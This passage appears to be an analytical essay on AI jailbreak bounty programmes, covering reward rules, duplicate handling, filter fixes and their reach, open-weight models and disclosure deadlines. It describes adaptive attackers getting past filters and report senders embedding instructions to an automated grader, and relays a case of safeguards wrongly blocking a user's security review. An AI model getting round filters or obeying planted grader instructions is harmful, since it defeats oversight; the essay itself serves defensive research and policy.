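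People who use the same tools will also tend to find the same jailbreaks. If five researchers find one on the same day and only the first report earns the $50,000, each will earn $10,000 on average. Anyone who spends a day checking their result will probably not be first, so the rule rewards people for sending unchecked reports. The company could remove the pressure to be first by dividing the reward among everyone who independently reports the jailbreak within, say, a week. It would have to know who the participants are, as companies running private programmes already do, because otherwise one person could claim several shares under different names.

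### Checking a jailbreak by machine

A model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt, so a jailbreak may appear to work by luck. Suppose a tool tries 1,000 prompts, one of which gets a forbidden answer 80% of the time and the rest 1% of the time. Running each prompt once would produce about ten lucky successes, and probably the real one too. A sender could submit all of them with genuine transcripts.

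If the company runs each reported prompt three more times and requires two successes, it will keep the real jailbreak 90% of the time and almost never accept a prompt that worked only by luck. This takes a few seconds of computing. A human checker with only the transcripts could not tell the two apart.

The programme must also judge whether the answers are harmful, and an automated grader can make mistakes. Suppose that ten out of 1,000 reports are genuine, and that the grader passes 95% of the genuine ones and 2% of the rest. It will pass about 29 reports, of which only nine or ten are genuine. A person could then read those 29 instead of all 1,000, but if the company paid out automatically, it would spend about $990,000 on worthless reports.

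The error rate may also rise once money depends on the result. The sender's prompt influences the answer the grader reads, so a sender may get the model to produce an answer that looks dangerous but contains nothing useful, or one that includes instructions to the grader. An automated tool can search for answers that fool the grader as easily as for real jailbreaks, especially if it receives a verdict after every attempt. The company can make this harder by limiting attempts and having an expert read every answer before it pays. It should also run the grader on answers experts have already judged, to detect changes in the error rate.

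### When are two jailbreaks the same?

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude issues that the company already knows about. Such a rule is hard to apply to jailbreaks because two prompts can look different but work in the same way. In the earlier bookshop example, two customers might get the endings of different novels by asking in the same odd way, even though their questions would share hardly any words.

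If only identical prompts counted as duplicates, the company would pay both customers, as well as anyone who had a machine reword the question a thousand times. If all prompts with the same effect counted as duplicates, the company would pay for only one universal jailbreak, because they all unlock the same forbidden questions. Software researchers have argued over similar rules. In Sherlock's *Juging Contests*, a participant put up 52 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, to argue that the judges should group all reports with basically the same effect.

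For jailbreaks, a more useful rule would treat two prompts as duplicates if they depend on the same method, whatever their wording. The company can look for evidence that they do by fixing the first jailbreak and running the second again. The same test helps it detect a finder who has deliberately split one jailbreak into several reports. But the result depends on the fix. If the company blocks only the exact wording of the first prompt, the second will still work and look like a new discovery. If it makes the model refuse far more requests of every kind, it may also stop jailbreaks that use different methods, and it could then call those duplicates and avoid paying for them.

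The company should therefore judge a second report by what it already knew when that report arrived. If the first report had revealed the method, the second is a duplicate, even if the company had not yet fixed anything. Otherwise, the second finder deserves the reward, even if a later fix stops both attacks.

Finders cannot check whether a report is a duplicate, because the company keeps earlier reports secret. Sherlock, which runs bounties, forbids its customers to call a report a duplicate without clear evidence of where the issue had already been made public. An AI company cannot meet that standard for a jailbreak it has kept private. It could instead give each report to an independent expert on arrival. The expert could then confirm that an earlier report used the same method, without showing that report to the second finder.

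Duplicate reports can still be useful. If several people find the same jailbreak independently, attackers are more likely to find it too, so fixing it is more urgent. A small payment for duplicates would encourage people to keep sending them, but it would need to end once the jailbreak became public, because anyone could then copy it.

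## What does a company gain from a report if jailbreaks cannot be fixed one at a time?

A jailbreak report is worth paying for as a way to fix a model if it helps the company stop many related jailbreaks without making the model refuse too many harmless requests. In experiments from 2024 to 2026, fixes trained on a few examples stopped most jailbreaks that worked in the same way, but few that worked differently. These fixes are much less effective once attackers adapt to them, and they don't protect copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

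If jailbreaks cannot be fixed one at a time, a company that pays for one is mostly buying an example it can use to improve its safeguards. OpenAI declined to pay for jailbreaks in 2023 because they were not discrete bugs, and added that dealing with them "often involves substantial research and a broader approach", according to TechTarget. Its later biology bounties fit this view. When it invited researchers to attack ChatGPT agent in 2025, it wrote that it was working to strengthen the protections on that model "and other models". These bounties pay the most for universal jailbreaks, which reveal a weakness in the safeguards as a whole. In its public safety programme, however, OpenAI still wants flaws outside its listed categories to have a discrete remedy.

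### How a company can respond

A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, though getting users to install the fix takes longer. A company that runs a model on its own servers can update it for everyone at once, but it has no faulty line to correct. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody knows which of them to change to remove one jailbreak and nothing else. The company has four main alternatives.

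| Response | Speed | Reach | Side effects | Does it last into the next model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch, for comparison | Quick to write, slow to install everywhere | One flaw | Usually few | Yes, if the code stays |
| Retraining the model | Often months | Possibly wide, but hard to predict | Wrongful refusals, possible loss of ability | Only if the company repeats the training |
| Updating a filter | Hours to weeks | Mostly jailbreaks of the same kind | Wrongful refusals, computing costs | Largely |
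| Closing accounts | Immediate | One person, until they open another account | Can shut out honest researchers | Yes |
| Withdrawing a feature or model | Immediate | Every jailbreak of it | Everyone loses the feature | No, if the feature returns unchanged |

*JailbreaksOverTime* explains that retraining a leading model takes so much time and money that its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. Companies can update a separate filter much more often. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, now needs 16 to 24 hours to adapt its filter to a new threat. Anthropic responded to the Amazon report with two of these measures. It withdrew Fable 5 and, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, brought it back with a new filter 19 days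 after the US government imposed export controls.

Closing an account stops one user, but the jailbreak still works for others. OpenAI accepts reports of ways to evade its bans, so it evidently expects some people to try.

A filter can remain useful after the model it protects is replaced. Anthropic compared two filter systems guarding different Claude models and judged that the difference in models mattered little, because the whole system's resistance to attack depends mostly on the strength of the filter. Ming and colleagues retrain their filter from scratch each time on all the examples they have kept, and got similar results when they started from other base models. The collection of examples, which reports help to build, is therefore the most durable part of a fix.

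None of this helps unless the company acts on the report. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a complaint from a researcher who, with colleagues, described several ways past Anthropic's safeguards in July. The researcher says that in December a jailbreak still worked and the company was not answering emails. This is one person's account, and a company may have reasons to leave a minor jailbreak unfixed.

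### Does fixing flaws use up the supply?

Fixing a flaw leaves attackers with fewer to find, but this makes little difference if the system's supply of flaws is practically endless. Software researchers have argued about this since 2004, when Rescorla questioned in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* whether finding flaws was doing any measurable good.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If they report it, the maker announces a fix, and attackers who read the announcement go after machines that have not yet installed it. Call the cost of those attacks *A*. If the researcher says nothing, there is a probability *p* that an attacker finds the flaw later. That attacker exploits it secretly at first, which costs a further *B*, and then the flaw becomes public and the same attacks follow. Reporting lowers the expected harm only if

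*p*(*A* + *B*) > *A*.

With invented costs of $1 million for *A* and $250,000 for *B*, reporting does more good than harm only if the chance of rediscovery is above 80%. A chance that high is plausible only if there are so few flaws that people keep finding the same ones. In that case, discoveries should become rarer as a program ages. Rescorla looked for such a decline in four operating systems and found no clear trend. Even an analysis biased towards finding a decline implied that finding half of the flaws takes about two and a half years.

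Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, replied that Rescorla's database did not reliably record when each flaw had first appeared. They traced 140 flaws in the operating system OpenBSD back to the version that introduced them. People reported 58 of the flaws present at the start in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study, and 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter estimated that about two-thirds of the original flaws had been found by the end. So the supply of flaws was shrinking, but slowly, even though OpenBSD's developers put security first.

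*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended Ozment and Schechter's OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both became more secure with age, although newer code was not necessarily safer. A fall in reports can also mean that fewer people are looking, and Ozment and Schechter had no measure of effort. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, the number of people contributing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes.

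The number of old flaws left in OpenBSD could fall because the old code stayed in use. At least 61% of the lines in the last version studied had not changed since the first. AI companies replace their models far more often, so a fix that exists only in one model is lost when that model is replaced. Fixes accumulate only if the company carries its filters and examples over to the next model.

Jailbreaks of a hosted model are in one respect a much easier case than Rescorla's, because the company can block a jailbreak for every user without announcing anything. *A* is therefore close to zero, and a private report reduces harm if there is any real chance that an attacker would find the same jailbreak. When to publish is a separate question.

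That still doesn't make a report worth $50,000. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers could find any of 200 jailbreaks equally easily. After ten reports, 95% of the jailbreaks would still work if each fix stopped only the one reported, compared with 35% if each fix stopped 10% of those remaining.

### The value of a report

The value of a report as a repair is

*h* + *rH* − *C*.

Here *h* is the harm prevented by blocking the reported jailbreak, *H* is the harm that related jailbreaks would otherwise do, *r* is the reach of the fix, and *C* is the cost of the harmless requests that the fix makes the model refuse. Both *h* and *H* should leave out harm that would happen anyway, such as when the attacker would switch to an unrelated jailbreak or another company's model.

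In a hypothetical example, blocking the reported jailbreak prevents $20,000 of harm, and related jailbreaks would together do $400,000 of harm. The fix makes the model refuse 50,000 harmless requests, at a cost of $1 each.

If the fix has a reach of 5%, it prevents another $20,000 of harm among the relatives. The total benefit of $40,000 is less than the $50,000 cost of the refusals, so the company is better off not deploying the fix, and the report has no value as a repair. If the reach is 80%, the fix prevents $320,000 of harm among the relatives and the report is worth $290,000. The fix breaks even at a reach of 7.5%, or at 20% if the company also pays a $50,000 reward.

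The company can often increase the reach by making a filter stricter, but this also causes more wrongful refusals. If a stricter filter stopped 95% of the relatives and refused 150,000 harmless requests, the report would be worth $250,000, less than with the milder filter.

The value of a report also depends on earlier ones. After a fix with a reach of 80%, the remaining jailbreaks in the family would do only $80,000 of harm, so another report from that family is worth much less than the first, while a report from an unrelated family keeps its full value. This supports paying only for new techniques, as Anthropic does. A fix with a wide reach also gives finders less reason to hold back variants.

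### How far fixes reach in experiments

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a company could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing one example. They gave their defences one successful example of each of six known attack strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, which the team used to train filters. Averaged over three target models, the best filter cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%, and that of variants the team had altered to get past defences by 93.6%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly.

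Much of the filter's effectiveness came from the imitations. When the team trained the filter only on repeated copies of the original examples, about 12% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.3% when it used all the imitations. A company willing to spend computing time on a report can therefore get a lot from it, and may not need to pay the finder for dozens of similar examples.

Later experiments have found similar results within a family of jailbreaks. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that started with no rules and received attacks in batches of 20. It wrote rules from the first batch, and after that, almost no attacks from any of the four methods tested succeeded. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter reached its best performance against simple jailbreaks after two updates. It took longer to learn to stop more complex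 ones, and often never stopped as many of them.

A filter trained on known jailbreaks catches far fewer from unfamiliar families. *JailbreaksOverTime* used 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. A filter trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining the filter weekly on its own labels kept misses to 0.3% over the whole period, because most new jailbreaks differed only a little from earlier ones. But the filter caught only 10% and 14% of the successful jailbreaks from two machine-generated families that were not in its training data.

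The most useful evidence on how far a fix reaches comes from Ming and colleagues, because they fixed six problems one after another and retested all six after each fix. The problems were real failures of Sangfor's filter in spring 2026. Three were jailbreak techniques, and three were harmful subjects that the filter had not learned to recognise. They scored the filter with F1, a measure out of 100 that falls when the filter misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones.

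| Round | Problem fixed | Score at the start | Score just before its own fix | Score just after its own fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A jailbreak technique | 73 | 73 | 97 |
| 2 | Misinformation about territory | 22 | 25 | 99 |
| 3 | Misinformation that could cause injury | 61 | 70 | 99 |
| 4 | Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 |
| 5 | Another jailbreak technique | 84 | 87 | 98 |
| 6 | Another jailbreak technique | 58 | 69 | 97 |

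The difference between the first two score columns shows how much fixes for other problems helped. In rounds 2 to 6, these fixes account for 4% to 27% of the total improvement. For the technique in round 6, five earlier fixes together raised the score by 11 points, and the fix for that technique then added 28.

The fixes worked much better on other attacks from the same family. The team also tested the filter on published attacks that used the same three techniques but were not in its training data. The fix for each technique raised the score on the matching attacks, from 75 to 94, from 89 to 98 and from 77 to 92. Earlier fixes also lasted, with the score for the first technique still at 96 after all six rounds.

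These results come from Sangfor, which sells the filter. Its system needs more than a single report, so staff first spend about two hours confirming the problem and collecting at least 30 examples. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further help. It failed twice on the other, a jailbreak in a language that the models writing its training examples handle poorly, and staff had to take over.

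A report is also worth more when the company's own monitoring would have missed the jailbreak. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on the same six problems, it never adapted to the two kinds of misinformation, because it learns only from requests that look unusual and the misinformation requests looked ordinary.

A report is also worth more when a single successful jailbreak could do great harm. Peng and colleagues point out that learning quickly from attacks works best when each one does little damage, because the company can fix the weakness before much harm builds up. This approach may be inadequate if one answer could directly cause a disaster. A researcher's report can give the company an example before anyone is hurt, which is a good reason to pay for biology jailbreaks even if monitoring is enough for milder ones.

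### Attackers who change their approach

Most of these experiments measure a fix's reach against attacks that do not change in response to it. Peng and colleagues created their variants without adapting them to the new filters, and *JailbreaksOverTime* assumes that attackers do not adapt to the detector. Real attackers can keep trying new attacks until one works.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested static defences against two automated attackers that learn from their failures. A filter that had stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks let through about one in three once the attacker adapted. A company that measures a fix's reach on the day it deploys the fix is therefore likely to overestimate it.

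In the earlier invented example, if adaptation cut the reach from 80% to 50%, the report would be worth $170,000 instead of $290,000. A fix can still be worthwhile when determined attackers eventually get around it, because it slows them down and stops people who only copy what others have posted. But a company that expects attackers to adapt should value a report partly by how long the fix will last and expect to need new reports.

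Some reports lead to a better design as well as a better-trained filter. After people found two classes of weakness in its earlier system, Anthropic switched to a filter that evaluates each answer together with the question. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system and two in 226,000 attempts on the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but with so few discoveries, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in four. The new system's only universal jailbreak also took much longer to find.

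### What wrongful refusals cost

The new filter used about 50% more computing power than the old system, but Anthropic later found a way to run its filters with less than a fortieth of that computing power. In a trial on real traffic, the resulting system flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the company's first filters. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, but the drop shows that stronger safeguards don't have to refuse more.

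A fix can also reduce wrongful refusals. Sangfor's original filter caught 97% of harmful requests that used the jailbreak technique from round 5, but only because it blocked most requests written in that style, including 67% of the harmless ones. After the fix, it caught 98% of the harmful requests and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones. In the formula, *C* was negative, so the fix would have been worth making even if it had stopped no further attacks.

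It is harder to avoid blocking harmless requests when harmful ones ask for the same thing. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocks more harmless coding requests because people who defend software need much of the same information as people who attack it. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude to look for security problems in their own product. Claude found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it from continuing. The engineer could have applied for an exemption, but objected to waiting several working days and handing over identity documents.

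A refusal like this can leave a real flaw unfixed, so *C* can include harm to security as well as inconvenience. Such refusals also affect people who follow the rules. As ./techtipsy complains, criminals don't apply for exemptions, because they can use models without safeguards.

### Models that cannot be recalled

Many of those models are open-weight, meaning the developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer. The developer cannot update or delete those copies, see how people use them, or block anyone from using them. Users can leave out any filter that came with the model and train the model further so that it stops refusing requests.

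The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it. In the earlier example, a fix with a reach of 80% prevented $340,000 of harm and cost $50,000 in wrongful refusals. Suppose every honest user switches to the corrected version, but the people responsible for 90% of the harm keep the old one. The fix then prevents only $34,000 of harm and still costs $50,000, so the report has no value as a way to fix the model. The assumption about who switches is invented, but people who want a jailbreak to keep working have a reason not to update.

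The best time for a developer to pay for jailbreaks of an open-weight model is therefore before release, while it can still retrain the model or decide not to publish it. Anthropic used this timing for a hosted model in 2024. Even before release, a jailbreak report is less useful for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because people who can remove the model's refusals do not need a jailbreak. A bounty would do more good if it rewarded people for showing how easily users could remove the safeguards, or what dangerous help the model could give without them.

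A report about an open-weight model can still be useful to other companies. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, an interview from September 2026, covers jailbreaks that people found on small open-weight models and then used successfully on leading hosted ones. The makers of the hosted models could block such a jailbreak, but the developer of the open-weight model could do little about it. A buyer that serves several companies, such as 0DIN, is therefore better placed than that developer to pay for the report.

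Open-weight models also reduce what a company gains by fixing its hosted ones. If an open-weight model can give an attacker the same help, blocking the jailbreak on a hosted model prevents almost no harm, and *h* and *H* are both close to zero. Reports are worth most when the jailbreak unlocks abilities that only the leading hosted models have, and they become less valuable as open-weight models catch up.

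## When should a jailbreak be made public?

A jailbreak's existence should become public on a date fixed in advance, but a dangerous prompt should stay secret as long as it works on anyone's model. A deadline gives a company a reason to act sooner. This can work even if the finder publishes only that the jailbreak exists, when the company learned of it and whether it still works.

### Why companies fix flaws too slowly

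*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) studies how long a grace period a public body such as CERT/CC should give a software maker before making a flaw public. The maker decides when to release a patch, and a faster patch costs it more, while most of the harm from a slower one falls on other people. The maker counts only the part of its users' losses that comes back to it, for example through lost sales, so it typically patches later than would be best for everyone. A shorter grace period makes it patch sooner, because attacks increase after publication and the maker bears part of the added losses.

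Suppose, with invented figures, that a flaw causes losses of $9,000 a day until the company fixes it, and that the company bears $1,000 of this. Fixing the flaw within *t* days costs $8.1 million divided by *t*, so a fix in 90 days costs $90,000 and a fix in 30 days costs $270,000. Without a deadline, the company chooses *t* to minimise

8,100,000/*t* + 1,000*t*,

and takes 90 days. If it had to bear the full $9,000 a day, it would take 30. The table shows the effect of a deadline if publication multiplies all the daily losses by ten.

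| Deadline | Day of the fix | Cost of the fix | Losses from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | $90,000 | $810,000 | $900,000 |
| 30 days | 30 | $270,000 | $270,000 | $540,000 |
| 10 days | 28 | $285,000 | $1,750,000 | $2,035,000 |

With a 30-day deadline, the company finishes the fix on the last day. Waiting until day 31 would save it about $8,700 in work but cost it $10,000 in losses. Arora, Telang and Xu also find that the patch sometimes arrives just as the grace period ends.

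A 10-day deadline is worse than none. Fixing the flaw that quickly would cost $810,000, so the company takes about 28 days instead, and attackers have the published details for about 18 days before the fix. According to *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), software makers raised a similar worry with Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. They warned that a maker facing a deadline it cannot meet might stop trying to meet it, and that tight deadlines would push the team's reports ahead of more severe flaws that someone else had reported.

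Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2007) are less confident in deadlines. In their model, a single maker always releases a patch under the best disclosure policy, but not because of the threat of publication, and it may release one even without a time limit. This is consistent with the example above, where the company fixes the flaw without a deadline, but 60 days later than it should.

### Publication speeds up both sides

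The main evidence that publication hurries companies comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). It compares how quickly software companies patched flaws before and after disclosure, using records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. Disclosure made companies nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a company had a 1% chance of finishing a patch each day (an invented rate), it would have an even chance of finishing within about 69 days. At 2.5% a day, that falls to about 27 days.

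This estimate shows how makers behave once a flaw is public. A deadline is supposed to influence them before then, through the threat of publication, and that threat could have a weaker effect than publication itself.

Publishing a flaw also speeds up attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares attacks on flaws whose finders published everything with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack and made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets. This is good evidence for the AI companies' argument that publishing dangerous prompts helps attackers.

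Publishing a jailbreak helps attackers less if they could easily have found it themselves. In the model in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, releasing an update reveals the flaw to the attacker, and some users decide the update isn't worth installing. Disclosure can then be the best policy only if searching for unknown flaws takes the attacker little effort. For jailbreaks, this suggests that publishing an easily found method does less damage than publishing one that took an expert 100 hours to find, even if both unlock the same answers.

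### How long does a secret last?

Keeping a flaw secret protects people only until an attacker finds it independently. Estimates of how often this happens differ widely. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes a study by Ablon and Bogart, of the research organisation RAND, that followed a private collection of flaws and the tools for exploiting them. The risk that someone else would discover one of the flaws was 5.7% within a year and less than 1% within 90 days. According to Lawfare, the collection was small and possibly unusual.

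*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a rediscovery rate of 12.7% across its whole dataset, with 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android. For both products, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, much of the danger from rediscovery comes in the first month, so shortening a grace period from 90 days to 60 would avoid little of it.

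In an invented example, a company has a grace period of either 30 or 90 days to fix a flaw before it is published, and it uses all the time it has. It always finishes the fix within 90 days but has a 10% chance of missing a 30-day deadline, in which case publication does $1 million of harm. Each day, an attacker who has not yet found the flaw has the same chance of finding it. If the attacker finds it while it is still secret, attacks do $20,000 of harm a day until the grace period ends.

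| Chance that an attacker finds the flaw within 90 days | Expected harm, 30 days | Expected harm, 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $101,000 | $9,000 |
| 12% | $113,000 | $110,000 |
| 50% | $164,000 | $502,000 |

The longer grace period is much safer when rediscovery is rare, because the main danger is then publishing before the fix is ready, but the shorter one is much safer when rediscovery is common. At low rediscovery rates, tripling the grace period raises the harm from secret attacks about ninefold, because an attacker has about three times the chance of finding the flaw and, on average, three times as long to use it.

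In this example, the two periods are about equally good when the rediscovery rate is 12%. Herr and colleagues found a rate close to that, while RAND's 90-day figure is far below it. Neither study separately measures rediscovery by attackers, which is the rate that matters here.

Both studies also predate AI tools that search for flaws. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and that AI has increased the risk of several parties finding the same flaw. The team is therefore shortening the time between reporting a flaw and publishing its details. That period has been 90 days since November 13, 2026, and falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. It is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw, according to Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

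The team doesn't give makers more time to fix less severe flaws. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. But the damage still affects which period is better. In the example, if publishing an unfixed flaw did $10 million of harm instead of $1 million, the 90-day period would be better even at a rediscovery rate of 50%.

Nobody appears to have published a rediscovery rate for jailbreaks. The rate is probably high for methods that common automated tools can find, and lower for universal jailbreaks of well-defended models. A company could start to estimate it by counting how often a second person reports a method before the company has fixed the problem. This count would be too low because it omits people who find the method without reporting it, and because a private programme has few participants who could rediscover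 it.

### Who can use the warning?

People who learn of a software flaw can often protect themselves by installing the patch or switching off the affected feature. Arora, Telang and Xu find that when some users have a workaround, the public body should shorten the grace period before disclosure. But the people most at risk from a biology jailbreak may never have used the model, and a warning doesn't give them a practical way to protect themselves.

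Businesses that build products on a model are an exception. If the bookshop knew that a jailbreak existed, it could take its chatbot offline without seeing the prompt. A description of the weakness might be enough for it to add its own check for the names of murderers.

Attackers can study a software patch while users are still installing it, and Silvanovich writes that AI now lets them work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. Project Zero has therefore dropped the extra 30 days it used to allow for users to install patches. Users don't have to install updates to a hosted model, and attackers can't download an updated filter to see what changed, though they can keep testing prompts against it.

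Hosted models need less time before disclosure than most software, and a 30-day deadline for updating a filter would not be harsh for a company as quick as Sangfor. Gal-Or and colleagues point out that when a company can fix flaws almost instantly, a bounty programme's control over publication matters little to the company. That control matters more when the company has a backlog of reports, but users then stay uninformed for longer.

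### A deadline without a finished fix

Fixes for jailbreaks are rarely complete, so if publication has to wait for a complete one, the company can postpone it indefinitely.

Project Zero had a milder version of this problem with software. Silvanovich says the team often had to contact a maker several times to agree on whether a flaw was fixed. The team still tracks fixes, but it now publishes a flaw on day 90 whether the maker patches it on day 47 or never does.

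Applying that rule to a biology jailbreak would end the argument about what counts as fixed, but it could also put a working route to weapons advice in public. A finder who cares enough to report such a jailbreak is unlikely to publish it while it works, so the company would probably not believe the threat and would feel no pressure from the deadline.

Project Zero allows exceptions when publication would probably cause widespread harm that a delay would help prevent. It has granted five in 12 years. A biology bounty that used the same test might have to make an exception for nearly every valid report, so it needs a rule about what to publish as well as when.

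### What happens if secrecy never ends

If a secrecy agreement like the one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty has no end date, the company faces no deadline. In the first invented example, the company would take 90 days to make a fix that should take 30.

Secrecy can slow the company down further, because people who don't know about a jailbreak can't blame the company for leaving it open. If secrecy cut the company's own losses from $1,000 a day to $100, the company would take about 285 days to fix the jailbreak. The finder may be the only outsider who knows how long the fix is taking, and the agreement stops them from telling anyone.

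A company has other reasons to act quickly. It may care about the harm, and after Fable 5 it also has to consider that a government might force a model offline. These motives make each day of delay worse for the company, so it releases the fix sooner. But outsiders can't check how strong the motives are if they can't see the dates.

The companies' argument about attackers is a strong reason to keep prompts secret, and often the general method too, but a much weaker reason to hide how long a report has been waiting. Disclosing the wait can still help attackers a little, because it reveals that a jailbreak exists. If an attacker thinks there is an even chance that a model has a universal jailbreak, learning that one exists doubles the expected gain from searching. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, a company could reasonably ask to delay even announcing that a report exists until it has a first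 filter in place, as long as the delay has a limit.

### When one jailbreak works on several companies' models

Telling one company may leave its competitors exposed. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues developed attacks on open models and tried them on hosted ones. The attacks succeeded 87.9% of the time against GPT-3.5, 53.6% against GPT-4 and 2.1% against Claude 2. Those models are long out of date, but the spread shows that a finder cannot assume a method works on every company's model or on only one. The team told the companies before publishing.

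It is hard to choose a single publication date when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. If three companies need 5, 20 and 60 days to block it, publishing the prompt on day 30 exposes the slowest company's model for a month. Waiting for the slowest company gives it no reason to hurry. Cavusoglu and colleagues find that when several makers share a flaw, even the best policy can't guarantee that all of them will release a patch. When that policy does get a patch from every maker, its grace period falls between the periods that would suit each maker alone. A finder who publishes only the status of each company's fix can avoid this compromise by giving each company its own deadline.

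The finder also has to know whom to tell, and a secrecy agreement with one company may forbid telling the others. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems and shared infrastructure for sending the reports to everyone affected. It also calls for companies to run disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and give researchers safe harbour. It cites jailbreaks that transfer between companies' models as a reason for urgency.

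In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This agreement could get a jailbreak report to several companies quickly, but it does not give outside finders or the public a date by which anyone must act.

Someone also has to pay for a shared report. *Cost Sharing Security Information with Minimal Release Delay* (Guo, Yang and Babar, 2020) studies how several organisations could jointly buy information about one flaw. Those that pay receive it at once, and the others receive it free after a delay. The delay gives organisations a reason to pay, but the goal is to keep it as short as possible.

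To restate one of their examples in dollars, suppose that a jailbreak report costs $50,000 and is useful for 100 days. Access for all 100 days is worth $45,000 to one company, $40,000 to another and $13,000 to each of two more, and this value falls evenly to zero over that time. The first two companies pay $25,000 each. The other two have to wait 62.5 days, because if the wait were any shorter, the company with the $40,000 value would be better off waiting too than paying $25,000.

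That company can do better by lying. If it claims the report is worth only $13,000 to it, the rule divides the cost equally among all four, and the company pays $12,500. Guo and colleagues design another rule that removes the incentive to lie but lengthens the wait. The longest wait can be up to four times that of their benchmark.

Even 62.5 days is far too long to leave a model open to a dangerous jailbreak. It would be safer to warn every affected company about such a jailbreak immediately and divide the cost by a formula agreed beforehand, such as one based on each company's revenue. Whoever runs the exchange should not profit from selling early access. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a broker who sells information about flaws to subscribers has an incentive to leak it, because attacks on non-subscribers make a subscription more valuable.

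### Publishing the dates and keeping the prompt

Project Zero already publishes some information about flaws that are still secret. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would list each flaw within about a week of reporting it. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* gives the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. One entry lists a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks, reported on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027.

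Willis explains that the list is partly for cases where one company's product contains another's. The supplier may have released a patch that the company using its product has not yet passed on to customers. Businesses that build on AI models are in a similar position, particularly if they run their own copy of an open-weight model and have to install any fix themselves.

A jailbreak list could use the same columns, plus one for the broad kind of harm and one for the result of a retest. An independent expert would rerun the jailbreak, along with variants the company had not seen, and publish only whether they still worked. This would replace a dispute over whether the company had fixed the jailbreak with a test result it doesn't control.

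Publishing these facts can lead the company to fix the jailbreak sooner if delay then harms the company, for example by losing it customers or regulators' trust. In the first invented example, suppose the finder publishes a notice on day 30 but keeps the prompt secret, so attacks don't increase. If the notice costs the company $3,000 for every further day the jailbreak works, the company finishes the fix on day 45 instead of day 90. If it costs $8,000 a day, the company finishes on day 30, as it would if the finder threatened to publish everything.

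It is uncertain whether a notice would hurt an AI company that much, but bad publicity has changed companies' behaviour before. Gal-Or and colleagues cite a study by Tang and Whinston (2020) in which publicly listing and ranking organisations with negligent security made them less negligent. The listing also had some effect on unlisted organisations.

Companies could publish summary statistics instead of individual reports, which would reveal less to attackers about any one model. Suppose one company receives 40 valid reports and resolves 36 by the deadline, while another receives four and resolves one. Publishing the number of reports would make the first company look ten times worse because it attracted more finders. Publishing the share still open after the deadline would give both companies a reason to act on the reports they have. That share is 10% for the first company and 75% for the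 second. Each company could still improve its figure by rejecting difficult reports as invalid, so it should also publish the number of rejections and let an outside expert review a sample of them.

A delayed summary could add what other developers need to learn from a jailbreak, such as which kind of safeguard failed and what improved it. The company and the finder could agree on the wording before publication, and the outside expert could decide if they disagree. The prompt itself could be published once it no longer worked on any affected hosted model, provided it would not help someone build another jailbreak. If the jailbreak also works on open-weight models, the prompt might never be published.

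## What can be concluded when nobody claims the reward?

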